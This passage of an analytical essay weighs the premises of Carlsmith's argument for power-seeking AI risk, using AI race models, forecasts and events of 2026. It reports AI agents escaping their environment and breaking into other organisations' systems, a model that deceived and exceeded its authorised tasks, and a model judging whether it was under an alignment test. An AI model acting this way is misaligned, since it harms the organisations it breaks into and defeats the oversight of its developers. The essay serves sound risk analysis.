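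Companies have since worked hard to build systems that do use it. Coding agents are the most developed example. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that by October 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, although people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes.

Personal agents are newer. OpenAI launched an agent called Dots in September 2026 and opened it to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026), Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through their users' accounts on their own initiative. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

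That is fast growth for a new product, but still less than 1% of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Some people who set up a Muse account may also have stopped using it.

These products are better evidence for the incentives premise than the popularity of AI in general, because they show what a company does when it could sell either kind of system. OpenAI already had one of the world's most popular chatbots and built agents as well. Researchers who would prefer something other than agents have mostly proposed alternatives rather than built them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests a non-agentic "Scientist AI" as a safer but still useful alternative to "the current agency-driven trajectory". If someone builds it and it proves as valuable as agents, the premise will look much weaker.

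Investment figures are harder to interpret. In a late 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the total capacity of very large ("hyperscale") data centres to reach 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. The median superforecaster expected 86. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), thinks the construction will be among the largest peacetime investment booms in US history, but he calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

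A data centre can run a chatbot or a translation service as easily as an agent, so this construction mainly supports the claim that companies want capable AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees will each be valued at $10 billion or more. This question is closer to the incentives premise because a company that small would probably need AI to plan and carry out most of its work. The median expert gave even odds that there would be three such companies by the end of 2032, and the median superforecaster by the end of 2033.

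### How much of the APS definition these agents meet

An APS system has to outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, and some AI now plausibly does. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents working together solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in 88 hours. Carlsmith's definition allows a group of systems to count, but it also requires nearly full automation of the tasks, and Google DeepMind's programmers were still involved in most changes to its code. An agent that answers email for $20 a month is also far from outperforming the best humans at strategy.

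Planning is easier to find. A system that writes a business plan on request counts as a planner under the 2021 definition only if it chooses its words for their effects. An agent that compares flights, buys one and puts it in the calendar comes much closer, even if it has no goals between tasks. Carlsmith wrote in a 2025 essay that existing agents had several of the features that dangerous power-seeking requires, at least in weak forms. They could plan, their plans drove their behaviour, they followed those plans through, and they cared to some degree about outcomes in the world.

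Strategic awareness is the least certain part. Language models can describe what would happen if they had more computing power or if someone tried to turn them off, but an APS system must also use that information when it plans. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it might be in an alignment test. This is evidence that a model can reason about its own situation, but it doesn't show that the model takes power into account when it plans an ordinary task such as booking a flight.

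Carlsmith also found it hard to judge whether current agents consider plans for going rogue, or care about outcomes far enough ahead to make such plans worthwhile. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task has no time to hack into extra computers and use them. He saw no strong commercial case for AI that optimises over an unlimited future, though an AI helping a company grow for five years would need some patience. These doubts affect the later premises more than this one, because the APS definition doesn't set a minimum time horizon.

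The best agents of 2026 therefore meet only part of the definition unless it is read generously. The incentives premise can still be true, because it requires only that people have strong reasons to build APS systems once they can. Customers would pay for the parts that are missing. A coding agent that needed no human help would be worth more than one that did, and an agent that understood its owner's rivals would negotiate better.

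Suppose a forecaster starts with an 80% probability that the premise is true, and thinks the agents on sale in 2026 were five times as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. Her odds rise from 4:1 to 20:1, a probability of about 95%. The remaining 5% covers the chance that narrow agents turn out to be good enough for nearly everything, or that laws and fear of accidents make broader ones a bad investment.

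### The autumn fall in AI shares

Incentives to build capable AI can also weaken. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026) put the index about 12% below its October record. Chip companies' shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026).

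Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors doubted companies could finance their plans or earn enough from them, and thought the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections might slow the construction of data centres. These worries are mostly about how much money will go into AI of any kind, and none is about whether an AI that plans is more useful than one that doesn't. They therefore bear more on when people can afford to build APS systems than on whether they would want to.

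Experts had also allowed for such a setback. In the Forecasting Research Institute's late-2025 survey, the leading AI companies were worth $14.2 million per employee, and the median expert gave a 25% chance that the figure for 2026 would be $13 million or less. Some panel members thought the boom was a bubble, while others expected agents to bring in far more revenue without more staff.

If a fall like this was three-quarters as likely with the premise true as with it false, the forecaster's odds drop from 20:1 to 15:1, and her 95% becomes 94%. She should lower her probability much more if customers cancelled their agents but kept their chatbots. OpenAI was still making Dots available to more people in December.

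### What certainty would do to the total

Increasing the probability of the incentives premise in Carlsmith's calculation from 80% to 95% raises the total from 5.1% to 6.1%. At 100%, the maximum, the total is 6.4%. If his other figures stay the same, the usefulness of agents can therefore add at most 1.3 percentage points through this premise.

The same calculation works for anyone who scored all six premises. The lower their score for incentives, the more the total can rise.

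| Who | Incentives | Product of the six scores | Product if incentives were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 44% | 48% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 11% | 18% |
| Nanda | 50% | 9% | 18% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 80% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Anonymous 1 | 50% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Superforecasters (2023) | 90% | 0.21% | 0.23% |
| Thorstad | 20% | 0.00002% | 0.0001% |

Nanda's total would double, but Thorstad's would rise fivefold and still be only about one in 900,000. Two of the 21 superforecasters were certain about incentives in their first answers, and both put the overall risk at practically zero. So the premise can't explain why some people expect catastrophe and others don't.

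Evidence against the premise could matter more than evidence for it. If Carlsmith had agreed with Thorstad's 20%, his total would have been 1.3%.

The possible gain is even smaller, by about half, in the three-step version of the argument, which leaves incentives out and gives the alignment premise 35% instead of 40%. If incentives have an 80% chance of being strong, those figures imply that the alignment premise has a 15% chance of holding when incentives are weak, because 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%. If strong incentives were certain, the 35% would become 40%, and the three-step total would rise from 4.6% to 5.2%.

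These calculations keep the other premises fixed. The incentives premise is only that incentives are strong, so it doesn't distinguish a profitable product from one that a government believes it needs to win a war. Incentives far above the threshold might make people more willing to use unsafe systems, but a forecaster should include that effect in her scores for premises 3 and 4.

### Counting incentives only once

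A forecaster may already have relied on incentives when she estimated premise 1, even though that premise is only that people could build APS systems at a feasible cost. Forecasts of AI progress often extrapolate spending on chips and research, and companies keep spending because they expect to sell the results. If she raises her probability for premise 1 because investment is growing fast, and then raises it again because the incentives are strong, she has counted the same fact twice.

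Forecasters can also count weak incentives twice, which makes the total too low. Suppose there is a 70% chance that demand for planning agents will be strong. APS systems have an 80% chance of becoming feasible by 2070 if it is, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Premise 1 then has a probability of 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%. If APS systems do become feasible, demand was probably strong, so premise 2 should get 56/65, or 86%, and the first two premises multiply to 56%. Someone who used the original 70% for premise 2 would get 46%, because they would count the risk of weak demand twice, as with the risk of Maria's late meeting.

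The wording of a forecast also matters, because premise 1 is about whether people could build APS systems, while many forecasting questions are about whether somebody has built something similar. Metaculus asked when the first AGI would be publicly known, and Good Judgment asked its superforecasters whether AGI would exist by 2070. AGI won't exist unless somebody has a reason to build it. A reader who uses one of these forecasts for premise 1 has therefore already included most of the incentives premise, and multiplying by another 80% for incentives would make the overall probability too low.

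Using different evidence for each premise helps. Falling costs and better test results bear on whether people can build APS systems. The most useful evidence about incentives is what people choose when they could have either an agentic system or a non-agentic one, such as whether a firm with a good advisory tool pays extra for an agent, and whether it keeps the agent after an expensive mistake. The forecaster should assign a probability to premise 2 by imagining that it is 2070 and APS systems are affordable, however unlikely she thinks that is.

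## Whether competition raises the chance that unsafe systems are deployed

A company that badly wants the profits from advanced AI can still wait until its product is safe, but waiting is harder when rivals are close behind. Carlsmith gave this competitive pressure as one reason he expected somebody to deploy misaligned systems, and one reason he worried that people would keep using them after the first disasters.

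Competition can make three of his premises more likely. It makes a flawed system look more attractive, since one that arrives first may outsell a sound one that arrives late (premise 3). It gives more developers a reason to risk deploying (premise 4), and it makes withdrawing a harmful system more expensive (premise 5).

### Who gains and who pays

Suppose a company expects to earn an extra $50 billion by releasing a model now instead of spending another year on safety. The early release adds a 1% chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the world as a whole would be better off if the company waited. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion. Its own expected loss is at most $10 billion, so releasing early looks profitable to the company.

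Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders an externality. Unlike ordinary pollution, a large enough AI disaster would also kill the people who caused it, which gives them a strong personal reason to be careful. But they would weigh their own lives against their own gains, and would count everyone else's lives only as far as they cared about those people.

The least cautious developer also matters more than the average one, because careful companies can't undo what another company releases. If five companies have similar systems, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that its system is safe to deploy, there is a 41% chance that at least one will make that mistake. The real chance is lower because the companies use similar methods and read one another's research, so their errors aren't independent.

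A cautious company can also fall behind its competitors. Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In July, 1,386 employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI progress. It describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories had a reason to stress this pressure because they wanted government help, but they also see it firsthand.

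Governments also face competitive pressure. In September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury giving the same reasoning, that the US can't pause because China won't.

### A model of the race

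Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this pressure into a simple mathematical model. It works like this:

1. There are n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
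4. With probability s, the winner's AI works. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
5. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by dropping precautions. If µ is close to zero, the team that takes the most risk wins.

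Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both begin with a safety level of 0.8, so each has a 50% chance of winning.

If one team cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win gives it roughly an 80% chance of success, so the extra wins raise its overall chance of success by about 0.8 points. The cut also adds one point of risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its overall chance by 0.5 points. The team therefore gains by cutting, and the other team has the same incentive. Both keep cutting until the gain and the loss are equal, at a safety level of 0.5.

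When no team knows any capabilities, the general formula is s = µ/(en), capped at 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, which is 50% in the example. In equilibrium, each team has a 25% chance of building a successful AI, compared with 50% if both had kept to complete safety, so the race leaves both worse off by their own standards.

More information makes disaster more likely in this example. If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, it chooses a safety level of half its capability. Even the most capable possible team chooses only 0.5, and less capable teams take more risk. The more capable team always wins, and its capability averages two-thirds when both teams are random, so the winner's average safety level is one-third and the chance of disaster is 67%.

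If every team's capability is public, the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, because the second team could then overtake it only with a safety level below zero. The average lead between two random teams is one-third, so the average safety level is also one-third and the chance of disaster is again 67%.

Putting other values into the formulas shows how much the answer depends on them.

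| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and so does a technology for which skill matters more than risk-taking. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 8 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 1.6% with five teams and 2.1% with two, because only weak teams take risks in this case and a weak team is less likely to beat four opponents than one.

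The result about information weakens the case for more openness between rivals. But Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust they would need to reach an agreement.

None of these percentages belongs in Carlsmith's table. A "disaster" in the model is the final bad outcome, so it covers premises 4 to 6 together, and nobody has measured µ or e for the AI industry. The model also assumes that a single winner takes everything and that each team knows exactly how much risk it is accepting. Real developers don't know this. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that there aren't even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes when AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. A developer who underestimates the danger will take fewer precautions than in the model's equilibrium, and one who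 overestimates it will take more.

Despite these doubts, teams can still run a large risk that all of them would prefer to avoid, even if none is reckless or stupid. This counts against the argument that companies won't deploy dangerous systems because a disaster would hurt them too, since in the model a disaster is the worst possible outcome for every team.

### When the team behind is the danger

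In the 2013 model, a close race between teams that know one another's capabilities is always more dangerous than one with a clear leader. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that whether a close race is more dangerous depends on who is behind and how hostile the rivals are. They modelled two states competing to use a powerful technology first. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, use a safer but weaker version, or use a more capable version that is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

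If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state isn't very capable, it holds back from risky technology unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If hostility is high and the lagging state is fairly capable, it will cut corners because taking risks is its best chance of winning, and the shared risk falls when it catches up.

This complicates the policy of staying ahead of China. Amodei wants the US to keep its controls on exports to China while seeking cooperation on safety. In the model, a bigger American lead lowers the risk if it leaves China too far behind for a gamble to succeed, but can raise it if China is still close enough to try. A lead of 6 to 12 months could fall into either case.

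Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can increase risk. Suppose the most capable version of a technology has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, so both states settle for a weaker version with a 5% chance. Researchers then halve the danger of the capable version to 15%. If that is low enough to tempt one of the states to switch to it, the risk of disaster triples from 5% to 15%. If the researchers get the figure down to 3%, everybody is safer than at the start. So progress on alignment doesn't reliably lower the probability of premise 4, because developers may respond by deploying systems they would otherwise have kept back.

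### Forces that punish carelessness

The models leave out most of what makes ordinary companies careful. Customers want products that do what they ask, so a lot of alignment work is also product development. Courts can make a company pay for harm, regulators can block a release, and staff can leave for a competitor they respect more.

Customers are good at punishing faults they can see. If one agent in a thousand deletes its owner's files, a company with a million customers will hear about it quickly. Customer pressure therefore lowers the probability of premise 3 for systems that misbehave in ordinary use, but it does little to lower it for the systems that worried Carlsmith, which behave well until seizing power is worth the risk.

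Liability has a similar limit. Amodei wants companies to remain responsible under existing law for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but he doesn't think liability is enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees, arguing that the incentives don't line up. One reason is that a court could hold the trillion-dollar company above responsible for all $10 trillion of damage and still collect only a tenth. Liability works much better for accidents that a company could survive, and those are mostly well below the threshold in premise 4.

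Regulation can make the race safer. In the example with two teams, if a regulator requires both to maintain a safety level of at least 0.9, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 10%, and each team's chance of building a successful AI rises from 25% to 45%. Both teams should therefore want the rule, which may help explain why so many employees of competing companies asked for government help.

A binding promise by one team also helps in this example. If one team commits to 0.9 and the other remains free, the free team's best choice is about 0.75, because it no longer has to cut so far to get ahead. The chance of disaster falls to about 20%. But the benefit shrinks as the number of teams grows. With five teams, a team that commits to 0.9 has almost no chance of winning, so the other four race as if it weren't there. The chance of disaster then falls only from 80% to about 75%.

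Amodei thinks a careful company can influence its rivals in a different way, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few did, he writes, those companies nearly always became much more interested in the practice. He says the same sometimes happens with customers and the media.

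This is believable for practices that are cheap compared with the salaries of top researchers. Recruitment seems less likely to persuade a company to give up a six-month lead. Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, and that his approach works best from the front, where Anthropic also speeds everyone up. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's standards are still far too low, so pulling other companies up to them doesn't make up for the extra speed. He also worries that candidates may praise a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts people.

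### Valuable technologies that people held back

AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, has looked for cases in which people gave up a profitable technology for the sake of others. Such cases would be rare if people always followed strong incentives. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if somebody could have expected substantial value from a technology and held back because of harms that wouldn't fall directly on them. A company that drops a product to avoid being sued doesn't qualify.

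Grace's 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists many candidates. Three of them show how much the strength of the incentive varies.

Group A streptococcus causes strep throat, can lead to rheumatic heart disease, and kills around half a million people a year. A US rule held back vaccines against it from 1979 until the mid-2000s, after an early trial raised fears that vaccination could cause rheumatic fever. A vaccine would have been enormously valuable to humanity, but the commercial incentive to develop one was much weaker because most of the deaths are in poor countries. Companies therefore gave up far less profit than the death toll suggests.

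**Recombinant DNA.** In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop some experiments that joined the DNA of different organisms, in case they created dangerous microbes. Researchers generally complied until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference the next year. Researchers were strongly tempted to continue, since the field was new and prizes were likely. But the biotechnology industry had barely begun, and the pause was short.

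The US ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and many countries signed a ban on these weapons in 1972. The US already had nuclear weapons and didn't need another way to kill large numbers of people, so it gave up little. The Soviet Union also signed the ban, then secretly ran a huge programme.

None of these cases involved people giving up a huge commercial prize while close rivals pursued it, as holding back advanced AI would require. The Soviet programme comes closest to a race between hostile states, and one side cheated. The recombinant DNA case is more encouraging because it shows that competing researchers can pause long enough to agree on rules.

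AI Impacts also looked specifically for examples of restraint, so its list can't show how often restraint succeeds, but it does disprove the claim that people never hold back. An essay on interest.co.nz makes the same point against the belief that innovations are unstoppable once people start working on them. These cases are a reason not to put premise 4 of Carlsmith's argument near 100%, but they are weak evidence for a much lower probability.

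### What AI companies did in 2026

Events in 2026 tested how several AI companies behave under pressure. According to Hendrix, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all intruded on other organisations' computer systems in the months before October. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development.

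The intrusions are mild evidence for premise 4, because they show that developers can lose control of their own agents. OpenAI's response is mild evidence against premises 4 and 5, because a small failure was enough to make a leading company stop some of its work. The response fits Carlsmith's hope for useful warning shots better than Soares's expectation that people would waste them. But the pause covered only parts of one company's development, and pausing a project is much easier than withdrawing a system on which millions of customers depend.

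OpenAI also held back a finished model, cancelling the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

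OpenAI had a model ready to sell and its rivals were close, but it didn't release the model. This is the best evidence from 2026 that competition doesn't always lead a developer to release a model. It should lower a forecaster's probability for premise 3 a little, because the model no longer looked attractive enough to deploy once it had failed its tests. It should also lower the probability for premise 4.

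Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably wouldn't count as a resisted temptation under AI Impacts' definition, though. Paying customers would notice a model deceiving them or exceeding their instructions, so OpenAI had ordinary commercial reasons to hold it back. The sacrifice was also limited, since the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. And the model's faults showed up in testing, so its cancellation is little evidence of what would happen in the harder case, where a model hides its objectives well enough to pass.

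Anthropic's decision looks more like a real sacrifice. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He also called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close; it would be half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival.

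The effect on AI progress may be far smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. The group's model suggests the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks.

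If that estimate is right, the delay is also weaker evidence of restraint, because losing a few days of progress sets a company back much less than losing six weeks. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is making other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Those moves could matter more than the delay, because they change what the company's best people work on.

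Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei suggested that a law could start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimated how much each wait would delay two milestones if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress. It assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

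| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

These are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects the world to need an international agreement. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. This concern corresponds to a high value of e in the race model.

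Twelve days before Amodei's announcement, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The statement's signatories accused Anthropic of racing recklessly towards AI that can build itself. The accusation is compatible with the delay, because a company can be more careful than its rivals and still move faster than is safe. Together they suggest that Anthropic's conduct should lower the probability of premise 4 only slightly.

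*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The public seems to agree. Hendrix found that in five differently worded US polls from 2026, between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

These opinions are weaker evidence of future caution than they seem. In the race model, every team would prefer that all teams were careful, yet they still cut corners. Similarly, a researcher can want the whole industry to slow down but keep working because it hasn't. A majority in favour of slowing is therefore about equally likely whether or not competition prevails, so on its own it should barely change anyone's probability for premise 4.

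It could matter more for premise 5. Governments find it easier to act after a disaster if voters and experts already support restrictions, and the employees asked in their July statement for the tools to be ready in advance. But the US government rejected a slowdown that most of its citizens seem to want, even after agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

### What this does to the scores

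Carlsmith's figures already allow for competition, so rivalry between AI companies is not in itself a reason to raise them. They should change if there is evidence that the rivalry is fiercer, or the restraint greater, than he expected.

Suppose a forecaster starts at his 65% for premise 4. She thinks the restraint OpenAI and Anthropic showed was 0.7 times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false, and that the intrusions and the government's refusal to slow down were together 1.2 times as likely. Her odds fall from 1.86 to 1.56, a probability of 61%. Someone who thought the government's attitude was stronger evidence for the premise could easily end up a few points above 65%. The evidence from 2026 doesn't justify a large move in either direction.

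Competition affects several premises at once, so even modest changes to each can change the total substantially. Adding ten percentage points to each of premises 3, 4 and 5 raises Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 9.3%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 2.4%. Raising the incentives premise alone to 100% would bring his total only to 6.4%. Adding ten points to the same three premises would raise the superforecasters' total proportionally more, from 0.2% to 1%, mostly because their 5% for disempowerment would triple.

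A low estimate for premise 5 therefore depends more on how rivals behave than a low estimate for any other premise. The superforecasters' 5% is reasonable if companies and governments would switch off harmful systems after a trillion dollars of damage, whatever their competitors did. One company's pause after a break-in is a single example of such restraint, with far less at stake.

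## Whether capability trends should raise the estimates

Many people become more worried about AI each time somebody releases a better model. Carlsmith noticed this in himself when he tried the language models of early 2023, even though he had expected AI to improve quickly. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he argues that people who expect such progress should account for it in their estimates before it arrives. Once they have, the progress should change their estimates only to the extent that it differs from what they expected.

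### Conservation of expected evidence

Under conservation of expected evidence, a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose a forecaster is waiting for a result that she thinks is equally likely to leave her at 5% or 20%. She should be at 12.5% now, because 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%. If she says 5% because nothing alarming has happened yet, she is ignoring the even chance that the result will leave her at 20%.

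She can still predict which way her credence will move. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 99% sure that Trump has won an election and is about to open the newspaper. There is a 99% chance that her credence will rise to 100% and a 1% chance that it will fall to zero, so the small likely rise and the large unlikely fall cancel out.

Carlsmith's main example is GPT-6, which was a distant prospect in 2023. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart", and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her estimate should already be 42%. Carlsmith worries that people asked in advance will instead say 10%, because the frightening model is still abstract, or might say 18%, because they guess that seeing it would raise their estimate only to 20%. They will then jump to 50% when a model they expected arrives.

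Carlsmith thinks his 5% estimate contained this mistake. It implied a risk of only about 8% if APS systems turned out to be feasible. On reflection, he expected that machines able to outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion would frighten him much more than an 8% risk suggests.

The rule also means that a credence should never have more than a one in ten chance of rising tenfold, because a one in ten chance would already account for all of its present value. Someone at 1% should therefore think it at most 10% likely that she will ever reach 10%. Thorstad, at one in five million, should see at most a one in 10,000 chance that evidence will ever take him to 0.2%. (By 2023, according to Carlsmith, Thorstad thought his figure was too generous and doubted that anyone could estimate the risk soundly.) The same limit applies to extreme pessimists, so someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe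 should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

Real people don't keep a full list of the credences they might hold later, and Carlsmith warns against clinging to an old number just to be consistent. He more than doubled his own estimate soon after publishing it, and when he published it he should have thought such an increase less than 50% likely. He suspects that he was wrong in 2021, and thinks it is best to say "oops" and move on.

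### Worry that should rise on schedule

Some people with low estimates should expect to become more worried for a while. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a passenger in a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that such a waterfall would be big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. After one mile she will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. She will probably see no sign, and her estimate will then rise to 10%, although she will still expect to survive.

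AI could be like this for someone who expects APS systems to arrive and to prove manageable. Her estimate should rise a little as the systems get closer, and fall later. But the passenger can't go from 8% to 50% just because the sign is missing. If the passenger's estimate does jump that far, either she has learned something about the size of the waterfall or her earlier estimate was wrong.

### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

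METR, the evaluator whose findings were among the best cruxes in the 2023 debate, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. Its staff time skilled people on software tasks, and a model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which they expect it to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. The tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and computer-checkable answers.

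The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person roughly a working week. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year at the older pace and about tenfold at the newer one.

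Long time horizons are hard to measure. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from an updated set that includes much longer tasks.

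Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the earlier growth in time horizons less impressive, but not the recent growth, which is all in the range where longer tasks are harder.

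METR also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the public figures. METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. It guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

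The doubling rests partly on a capabilities index that combines results from many benchmarks. METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

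Figures from OpenAI suggest an even sharper change. The company published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The models were tested only on OpenAI's own code, so the change may be smaller for other kinds of text.

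Scores on reasoning tests also rose quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzle environments and the leading models scored below 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

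### Who should have been surprised

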